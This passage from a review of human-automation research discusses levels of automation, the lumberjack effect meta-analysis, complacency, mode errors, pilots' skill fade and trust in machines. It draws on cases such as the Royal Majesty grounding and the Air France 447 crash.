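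An autopilot that flies the avoidance manoeuvre reduces workload by sparing a startled pilot a task that must be done in seconds. Loss of manual skill is an argument against it, because pilots rarely get to practise the manoeuvre. Situation awareness could worsen or improve, since pilots may understand less about why the aircraft is climbing, or they may have more time to look at the traffic display. Reliability matters more than it did when a pilot could decline to act on a false alarm. A wrong manoeuvre could also cause a new conflict with a third aircraft.

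Parasuraman and colleagues describe their model as an "objective basis" for such choices, which seems too strong. The criteria make designers less likely to overlook a consideration, but they are unweighted, so two competent designers could reach different answers about the autopilot.

Shipping has also adopted the idea of separate functions. In 2019 the certification company Bureau Veritas published guidelines, reproduced by the National Academies, with five degrees of automation. For each degree, the guidelines state whether the human or the system performs each of four functions. At the third degree, for instance, the system initiates actions but a human has authority over decisions. At the top two degrees, the system performs all four functions. These two differ only in whether the crew is always told about the system's decisions or told only in an emergency. That difference comes from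 the old ten-level scale and could matter a great deal to a crew.

### Endsley and Kaber's experiment

If full automation leaves people unprepared for failures and manual control wastes the machine's abilities, an intermediate level of automation might avoid both problems. Endsley and Kaber tested this idea in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided the work into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They then defined levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

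Thirty students worked at various levels of automation on a simulated control task that kept changing. The researchers made the automation fail several times to measure how well the students recovered.

In normal operation, performance improved most when the computer implemented the actions, but people recovered worse from a failure if they had not been implementing the actions themselves. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance was only slightly better. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

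That last result gives reason to doubt that a middle level of automation is a safe choice. Sharing a function with the computer can add work, because the person has to think up options, read the computer's and compare them. The experiment also suggests that which function the computer takes over matters more than the system's overall level of automation.

### What 18 experiments found together

By 2013 there were enough experiments for Linda Onnasch and three colleagues, including Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the 2000 model, to look for a general pattern. They combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They treated a system as more automated if it had higher levels within the four functions, or if it automated later functions such as choosing and acting. They compared only systems that could be ranked this way.

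Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the team worked with ranks, giving tied ranks to conditions that did not differ significantly. For each experiment, they calculated a correlation ranging from +1, if a measure always rose with more automation, to −1, if it always fell. They then averaged the correlations across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
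|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation improved routine performance and, less consistently, reduced workload. It also tended to reduce situation awareness and make people worse at taking over after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues called this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

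The routine benefit is the firmest of these results. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the situation awareness result only just met it. Results also varied between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, it fell with more automation in five, showed no effect in four and rose in two. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, one of those two, workload also rose with the overall degree of automation in the team's ranking, although it had fallen when the computer did the selecting. A single ranking can evidently hide the effect of automating one function.

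Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the point at which the drawbacks of automation increased. Six experiments had compared a system that only gathered or analysed information with one that also helped to choose the action. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The team concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures when a machine takes over some of the choosing, perhaps because choosing keeps them aware of the situation.

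The −0.90 figure is influential but rests on little evidence. The team's published correlations for individual experiments show that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from groups that included Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey. The proposed explanation also fits poorly with Endsley and Kaber's results, in which students had better situation awareness when the computer did the selecting. The boundary between analysing and choosing may well be important, but two experiments from closely related teams are not enough to establish that.

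A designer would also want to know how large the effects are, which ranks cannot show. Suppose automating a decision saves 30 seconds each time but adds two hours to the recovery from a failure. Automation then saves time overall if there is less than one failure per 240 decisions. If it adds ten hours instead, the break-even point is one failure per 1,200 decisions. The meta-analysis makes it likely that automation has both a benefit and a drawback, but gives the size of neither. It casts doubt on the advice that medium levels are best, since Onnasch and colleagues found no level that had the benefits without the drawbacks. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a human takeover would be critical.

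### Objections to ranking systems at all

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, told the department to stop using levels of autonomy. The Board thought that the levels focused attention on the machine, when designers needed to decide how to divide the thinking between people and computers. A single level for a drone can't describe that division, because it can change between phases of a mission and can look different to the drone's operator and to the commander who relies on its pictures.

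Johnson and colleagues had made a fuller case the year before, distinguishing two meanings of autonomy. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a task without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. A robot that can perform every part of a task but starts only when a person tells it to is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed, and a level in the middle of the scale would not show either fact.

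They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. A computer that narrows the options to a few sits at level 3, below one that suggests a single option. But if the person has no other way to see the options, the computer that filters them may influence the outcome more than one that suggests an option from a list the person can see. How autonomous a machine is also depends on how its task is defined. The driverless cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American robot race, could complete a set course but could not fetch groceries from a shop. Others could follow a road but not cope with traffic. They argue that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough.

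Johnson and colleagues prefer to start from interdependence, meaning what the person and the machine need from each other. For each step in a task, a designer lists what each one does and what it needs from the other. For example, when a computer asks a person to approve an action, the person may need to know the computer's reasoning and confidence, and the computer needs the approval and any limits on what it may do. Some of these dependencies are optional. A machine can finish a job without warning anyone that it is running late, but the warning helps the rest of the team.

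TCAS's four levels in the table above would be the same whether or not pilots told the air traffic controller about a manoeuvre, which some failed to do. A list of who depends on whom would include the controller's need to know. Such a list replaces levels as a way to find requirements, but it doesn't supply the missing predictions of how much better or worse people will perform.

Several airlines had already tried rigid levels of cockpit automation and abandoned them, according to a 2013 report by a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration, in a passage that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. The airlines found that the features can't be ranked in a single order, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other aids independently. Three such features give eight combinations, and nobody can say whether an autopilot with manual throttle is a higher level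 than hand flying with automatic throttle. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

Oil drillers reached a similar conclusion. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, a speaker said that a technical group had studied levels of automation over five or six meetings. The speaker then asked whether anyone in the audience found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson, who was there, was so surprised that he stood up to check that he had understood.

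### Do laboratory results hold in a control room?

The airlines and drillers found levels hard to apply. Jamieson and Skraaning, who run experiments in nuclear control-room simulators, go further and doubt that the laboratory findings apply to professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four show no consistent pattern. Airline pilots did better with more automation, air traffic controllers showed no difference on any measure, and in one of the two military experiments routine performance was worse with more automation.

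This is a good reason not to assume that the lumberjack effect holds for experts, but it's weak evidence that the effect is absent. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people performed when they had to return to manual work after a breakdown. And a zero in the meta-analysis means only that the experimenters found no significant difference, which happens easily in small studies.

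Jamieson and Skraaning therefore added an experiment of their own, which they published in full in 2019. Licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator with a computer system that guided them through test procedures for the plant's pressure-relief equipment. The operators worked by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve could fail to close. With more automation, operators handled these failures no worse and had better situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

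Four of the model's developers, including Wickens, Onnasch and Manzey, responded in 2020 in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection is that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The model predicts what happens when the automation breaks down or gives bad advice, but in the simulator the valve failed while the computer system kept working. A working aid might well help operators deal with a broken valve.

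They also object that the experiment measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between performance in normal running and performance during failures. This is puzzling because a table in Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier paper lists what appears to be the same experiment as showing no effect on routine performance.

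The operators' opinions support the defenders' view. When asked, they reported more problems with being out of the loop, meaning out of touch with what the automation was doing, as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance had not suffered. Wickens and colleagues reply that the questions addressed the model's predictions more directly than anything else in the study. Professionals may notice a risk that a few simulated failures don't expose, but they may also dislike a system that does more of their work.

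The objection about the valve seems right as a criticism of the test, but the result is still useful. Valves and pumps fail in real plants, and a designer needs to know whether an automated procedure will make operators worse at noticing. In this experiment it did not. Skraaning and Jamieson argued in 2024 that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly, since automation often goes wrong because something it depends on has failed. On a Turkish Airlines flight in 2009, a faulty height reading led the automatic throttle to cut power during the approach to Amsterdam, and the aircraft crashed. The throttle worked as designed but had the wrong information. A broken sensor lies somewhere between the failed valve in the simulator and the failed aid that the lumberjack model describes, and the experiments so far provide little evidence about it.

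### The case for keeping levels

David Kaber, Endsley's co-author in 1999, set off much of this argument with a 2018 article that defended levels while admitting that experiments on them had given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he wanted to keep levels because they are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. He also wanted finer descriptions of how people respond at each level, and tried writing them for the levels the car industry uses for automated driving.

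Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model that predicts poorly is risky in safety-critical design. They also reject the idea that critics must supply a replacement before anyone can discard a failed theory. Kaber had warned against discarding what is valuable in the theory along with its flaws, and they answer that the theory is still immature after 65 years.

Others in the exchange took positions in between. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others would address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. The commentary *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agrees with Kaber but calls for richer models and field studies of people using automation. John Lee, co-author of the standard review of trust in automation, contrasts two questions that *Towards a human centric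 taxonomy of automation types* summarises as "who does what" and "how to work together". He thinks levels, which answer only the first, may be insufficient for many systems.

Sheridan, one of the inventors of the ten levels, doubted that any model could do what designers wanted. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he argues that a science of dividing functions between people and machines may be unachievable, and that the design of large systems will remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error". This is a concession to the critics, but it counts against Johnson's method as much as against Kaber's.

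Kaber's later proposal, in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), gives levels a smaller role and assigns the rival methods to different stages of a project. Designers would use levels at the concept stage to identify feasible divisions of work and make a first estimate of their effects. During detailed design, they would add data from older systems and use Johnson's method to work out how people and machines will coordinate, then refine the results with prototypes. Once the system was in service, they would record how operators behaved and use that to correct the original estimates. This seems a reasonable use of levels, since a mistaken estimate is still easy to fix at the concept stage, provided someone tests it before operators have to rely on it.

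## Why do people supervise reliable automation badly?

Human factors researchers have proposed four main reasons why people cope badly when a machine they rely on breaks down, as in the lumberjack effect. People check a reliable machine too little, lose track of the situation it is handling, get confused about which mode it is in, or get out of practice at doing the job themselves. These causes need different remedies. Extra hand-flying practice won't help a pilot who hasn't noticed that the autopilot is off.

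### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic statement of the problem, begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates every task that can be automated and leaves the rest to the operator, whose job becomes "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator usually still has to watch the machine, and either take over when it fails or call someone who can.

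Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. An expert who has only watched for years may overshoot like a beginner, and can't easily tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. People mostly take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

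The operator also has to work out what has gone wrong. This requires knowing how the plant generally behaves, which people learn by running it and find harder to recall the less they use it. It also requires knowing what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over because of an alarm has no time for that.

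Watching the machine is also hard. Vigilance experiments have shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something that hardly changes. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also take more factors into account than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. That is a poor check if the owner installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

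Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned from manual control, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills. If she was right, a plant could run well for years before the lack of skill became apparent.

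Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Lecture slides from NASA give the example of a 1985 China Airlines flight whose crew failed to monitor engine thrust. One of the Boeing 747's engines lost power over the Pacific, and the autopilot kept the wings roughly level while the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

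Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies, and she ran no experiment to test it. The argument combines separate claims about attention, knowledge and skill, and later evidence supports some of them better than others.

### Early warnings from the cockpit

Aviation researchers had raised many of the same problems as open questions. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) observed that engineers could automate most cockpit functions and asked whether they should. Wiener and Curry suspected that automation had already gone beyond the best level, but they also saw its benefits. They credited the alarm that warns pilots of approaching ground with a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, despite its many false alarms, and they cited an analysis in which a 3% saving in fuel raised an airline's profits by 23%.

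They wanted to know whether people detect failures better when controlling an aircraft or when watching it, and whether a watcher needs time to get back into control. They also asked how quickly manual skills decay and how much practice would prevent it. They guessed that moderately reliable machines might be the most dangerous. People who run an unreliable machine expect faults and become good at handling them, and a very reliable machine has few faults. A machine in between could seem dependable and still fail fairly often.

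Their evidence came mostly from accidents, incidents and conversations with airlines. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the ground. An altitude warning chime sounded in the cockpit, but nobody reacted.

One training manager wrote to Wiener and Curry that good first officers became passive after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these pilots moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their en route training time. But Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on a loss of flying skill.

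### Complacency

Complacency means checking automation too little because it has usually worked. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the method more fully.

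In the 1992 experiment, 24 adults used a flight simulator to do three tasks at once: keep a moving target centred with a joystick, keep fuel tanks at the right level, and supervise a computer that monitored four gauges for faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The computer detected either 14 or nine of them, and the participant had to catch the rest. For half the participants, the number detected was the same in every block. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next.

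The researchers predicted that a machine with constant reliability would encourage people to form a fixed opinion of it early and stop questioning it. In the first ten minutes, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. After 40 minutes, people whose computer alternated in reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low among those whose computer was constant. Both groups had an average of four and a half missed faults to catch per block, so the number of faults doesn't explain the gap.

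For the last 20 minutes, the computer detected no failures. People who had worked with a computer of constant reliability improved during this period but still did worse than the others, though all had been about equally good at the task by hand. In the 1993 study, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whatever the computer's reliability. This result is hard to explain by boredom alone and suggests that complacency depends on how people divide their attention between tasks. A person who approves an AI agent's hundredth request while doing other work may face a similar problem.

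### Is it fair to call this complacency?

Neville Moray, a human factors researcher, objected that a missed fault doesn't show that anyone was complacent. A sensible operator with several instruments looks at each one as often as its failure rate and the harm from a miss justify, and will inevitably miss some faults that come and go between looks. In the 1992 experiment, an undetected fault lasted ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults the computer missed. To catch them all, they would have to glance every ten seconds, leaving less time for the joystick and the fuel. Moray argued that researchers had to compare how often people looked with how often they should have looked.

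The instructions in that experiment strengthen his objection. The researchers told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but also to focus on the other two tasks. Any fault they missed corrected itself. Participants who neglected the gauges a little were arguably following their instructions.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made the broader criticism in 2004 that "complacency" often just renames what it is supposed to explain. An investigator sees that an operator missed a signal, infers complacency, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's irony to the profession itself. It argues that human factors tends to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although its own remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) would rarely work without that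 variation. On this view, an operator who shifts attention towards where trouble usually starts is using a skill that the system needs.

The 1992 results partly counter Moray's argument. If people were dividing their attention according to failure rates, those whose computer missed seven faults per block should have watched it more closely than those whose computer missed two. Their detection rates did not differ significantly, though the groups were small. People should also have recovered fully once the computer stopped working, but they did not.

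In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey made the comparison that Moray had asked for. Participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded which ones people checked. People generally checked too few, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work and agreed with Moray that attention was central. They also concluded that experts are susceptible to the problem and that simple practice does not fix it.

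Operators do appear to supervise reliable automation badly, but they are not necessarily to blame. An operator who fits the checks into a full workload may be acting reasonably, even though the passengers, who would suffer most of the harm from a missed failure, would prefer more checks. The employer is responsible for providing time for those extra checks.

### Losing track of the situation

A person can watch a machine attentively and still be slow to take over. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this by having people choose routes for a car with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The help ranged from none to full automation. The system then failed, and people had to choose for themselves.

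People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant for the task. People who had kept some control over the decision lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was probably the change from actively working on a problem to passively observing someone else's solution. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who arrived early for their shifts. They were building up an interpretation of the readings, which they could not get from a glance at the panel.

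Automation does not always make people passive observers, however. It can improve or reduce their situation awareness, depending partly on what they do with the attention it frees. In Endsley's later experiment with Kaber, students understood the situation better when the computer selected the option. Bainbridge cites a simulator study in which pilots who used an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The autopilot may have been dealing with the weather for them, while in the emergency it gave them time to think.

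### Mistaking the mode

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine's controls do or what its displays mean. On the Airbus A320, pilots could use the same knob to enter a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. Slides by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list a possible mode error in the 1992 crash of an A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have intended a descent of 3.3 degrees but commanded 3,300 feet per minute. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as intended.

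Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied such errors through the 1990s, distinguished two kinds. In the older kind, a person takes an action that would be right in another mode, as may have happened at Strasbourg. In the newer kind, the machine changes mode by itself and the person doesn't notice. For example, an autopilot may switch from climbing to holding altitude when it reaches a height the crew set much earlier. *The Future Flight Deck* similarly warns that the number of autopilot modes may confuse pilots, especially because some change without pilot input.

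In a study published in 1994, Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator and gave them tasks designed to expose gaps in their knowledge of the automation. The pilots handled standard tasks well but had more trouble in unusual situations under time pressure, where some did not know which mode was active or what the system would do next. Sarter and Woods attributed much of this to automation that had many modes and gave weak feedback when it switched between them.

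These pilots were paying attention and had kept in practice, but a crew that checks a display every few seconds can still misread it if two modes look nearly alike. Telling crews to monitor harder will therefore not help much. Clearer displays and fewer modes are more promising.

### Which skills fade?

Wiener and Curry's question about skill decay has a fairly detailed answer for airline pilots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each pilot flew a simulator with different combinations of automation switched off. Sometimes they had to control the aircraft by hand from basic instruments, and sometimes navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route.

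| Task | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival, by hand | 1 of 48 |
| Holding assigned altitudes during arrival, by hand | 5 of 48 |
| Holding assigned speeds during arrival, by hand | 7 of 48 |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |

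The 16 pilots had kept most of their ability to scan instruments and handle the controls, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) turned off. They did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without an error. The others mostly remembered how to operate the radio equipment but made mistakes because they failed to consult the chart and plan the next step.

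The researchers also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have identified them. All 16 pilots noticed that a faulty altimeter was behaving oddly, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading was wrong. Fifteen of the 16 followed the false speed until the control column shook to warn of a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. Half the pilots set off this warning no more than twice, and the rest between four and 13 times.

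Casner and colleagues had no scores from before these pilots used automation, so they could not measure a decline directly. However, they describe a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues that tested trainees after they learned instrument flying and again after four months without practice. The trainees' hand-eye skills lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their other mental skills deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots showed a similar pattern, which makes skill fade a likely explanation.

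Some of the 747 pilots may have kept their skills by following what the computer was doing. Every two minutes or so, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Years of mind wandering could have caused the skills to fade, but perhaps weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

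### The *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island. The ship was 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after departure.

Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from speed and heading. It gave a brief, faint alarm and showed the change in small letters on its display. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, so the ship drifted by about half a mile an hour on average. The autopilot kept steering by these positions because its designers had not programmed it to recognise that the receiver had marked them as invalid. The autopilot also compared the GPS position with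 its own dead reckoning, but the two agreed because both were now dead-reckoning estimates.

The officers did not notice the error for about 34 hours, longer than the 24 hours that Lee and See give. They plotted the ship's position every hour, but always took it from the GPS. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have revealed the error. In the last few hours, one officer mistook a different buoy on radar for the one he expected. Another told the captain that he had seen the next buoy when he had not. When lookouts reported lights that should not have been there, he did not change course.

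The Board named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Complacency and a hidden change of mode probably both contributed, and each would have made the other worse. Officers who expected the GPS to be right had little reason to read its small letters, and positions that looked normal did nothing to make them suspicious.

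"Overreliance" describes what the officers did. Nobody had measured their trust in the GPS, and they may have relied on it for reasons other than trust, such as habit or the false belief that a serious fault would set off an obvious alarm. A single grounding also can't show how dangerous their routine was, because investigators don't examine the crews who check just as little and arrive safely.

### Air France 447

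Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed while the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

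The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Before the stall, the airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most.

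According to the BEA, the co-pilots had not been trained at high altitude to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft's design may also have misled them. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, sometimes showing a command to raise the nose. Later the measured speed fell so low that the stall warning stopped, and the warning came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

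Loss of situation awareness is the clearest of the four mechanisms in this accident. Skill fade is harder to establish because the co-pilots had never been trained in the relevant skills. Mode confusion is possible, but one co-pilot began to read aloud the message about the changed flight controls. The pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment also struggled with false airspeeds, but 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, so the failure did not make a crash inevitable.

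The accident is weak evidence of overtrust. The autopilot had disconnected itself and the crew knew it, so they had not left a failing autopilot in charge. They may have relied too much on the flight director, or they may have dismissed a correct stall warning as false, which would be closer to distrust. The BEA considered several explanations for their actions but could not determine from the recordings what the pilots believed.

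### Do practice and training help?

Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Aviation regulators eventually adopted both ideas. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Later that year it issued a rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add simulator training in stalls, unreliable airspeed and manual handling. The BEA had also recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude.

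Some evidence suggests that practice preserves handling skills. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in 2016 and found that those with less recent practice, particularly on long-haul fleets, flew a manual approach less precisely. Total flying experience mattered less. The researchers did not assign pilots to fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

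Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and manual control, but with 16 pilots they could easily have missed one. Eleven of the pilots at least sometimes hand-flew with the flight director on, which the researchers thought was probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp, because the display reduces the need to scan. Hand-flying is also the skill that lasts best without practice. Navigating by radio beacon caused the pilots far more trouble, and none of them practised it. A rule that only increases hand-flying time will therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed.

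Training for faults can also be too predictable. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the fault tests. In a 2013 experiment, Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots emergencies such as stalls, both as they were usually practised in training and as surprises. The pilots responded well to the familiar versions but more slowly and less consistently to the surprises. Bainbridge had noticed that operators learn to follow instructions but then have to think for themselves when the instructions don't cover a situation. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, using faults that only the trainer knows about.

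Training can also reduce complacency. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, people who had seen the aid fail during training later checked it more thoroughly. Showing people failures in training seems better than making a working system fail on purpose, which Bainbridge warned would destroy operators' trust in it. Another option is to return tasks to manual control at intervals, so that people practise during ordinary work.

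None of these remedies helps if a failure leaves no time to respond. Bainbridge thought that a person could take over a process that would stay safe for several minutes, and that well-practised manual responses might provide extra time in somewhat faster failures. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

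## How does an operator's trust rise and fall with experience?

Trust in a machine usually grows a little each time the machine works and drops sharply when it fails, though some people don't follow this pattern. Researchers agree less about what operators base their trust on and whether that trust fully recovers after a failure.

### Muir's theory

Muir, a human factors researcher, proposed in 1994 that people come to trust machines much as they come to trust each other. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee traces the theory to two accounts of trust between people. In one of these, the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna argued in 1985 that trust in a close relationship develops in stages. The first stage is predictability, as one partner learns how the other tends to behave. The second is dependability, a judgement about what kind of person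 the partner is. The last is faith that the partner will still be caring in situations where past experience is no guide.

The other account came from Barber in 1983. Barber thought that people who trust someone expect three things: that the natural and moral order will continue, that the person is competent, and that the person will honour any duty to put their interests first. Muir combined the two accounts in a grid. An operator's belief that a machine is competent, for example, could rest on its behaviour so far, on its general character or on faith in its future.

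Muir predicted that operators would base their trust in a machine first on its predictability, then on its dependability and finally on faith. A pump is predictable if it responds the same way each time to the same setting. It is dependable if the operator can count on the pump as a whole, and the operator has faith in it if they expect it to handle new conditions.

Muir also expressed trust as a formula, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) reproduce in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. The formula adds Barber's three expectations, each with its own weight, and their products. The products let one expectation change how much another matters. For instance, a machine's competence could count for less if the operator doubted that it would be used responsibly.

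### Experiments in a simulated milk plant

Muir and Moray tested the theory in two experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996). Participants pumped raw milk from a vat through a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised, hotter milk burned and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the vat. Participants could set the pump's rate by hand or leave it on automatic. In some sessions the pump did not deliver the rate requested, or its display showed the wrong rate.

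Participants rated the pump's predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. Muir and Moray then calculated which of the first three ratings best predicted overall trust as participants gained experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability, then predictability, which was the reverse of the order Muir had predicted. One plausible reason is that people new to a machine have no record to judge it by, so their trust can only rest on a general expectation that it will work. They can judge its predictability once they have used it for a while.

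The experiments also showed that trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that did not affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to separate equipment. Lee and See call this kind of discrimination functional specificity. Overall, though, trust changed very little with experience, which makes it harder to know how much the order of the predictors means.

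In a study published in 2021, Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with a reprogrammed version of the plant. Twelve male students took part, but three let the main vat run out of control and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers nine. They trained for at least eight sessions, then worked through nine combinations of pump and display behavior. The pump delivered the requested rate, 10% too much, or a randomly varying rate, and the display could be wrong in the same ways.

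| Point in the experiment | Variation in trust explained by predictability | By dependability | By faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| After first using the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| After the first training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| After the last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| After the session with an accurate pump and display | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability was the best predictor throughout, so the replication supported neither Muir's order nor the reverse. In a later experiment with engineering students, dependability was again the best predictor at most points, but faith was the best predictor for participants who understood how all the equipment worked.

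The questionnaire may explain much of this result. The dependability question was how far participants could count on the pump to do its job, and the overall trust question was how far they trusted it. These questions are nearly the same, so the answers were bound to agree closely. At two of the four points, the ratings of predictability and dependability were also so similar that the analysis could not reliably separate them.

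A second disagreement with the 1996 results has a similar weakness. In the replication, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine combinations, but the study measured responsibility by asking whether the pump performed the task it was designed for, which most people would call competence. The two studies are therefore consistent with the idea that operators trust a machine that seems to do its job, but they don't establish that trust passes through stages in any particular order.

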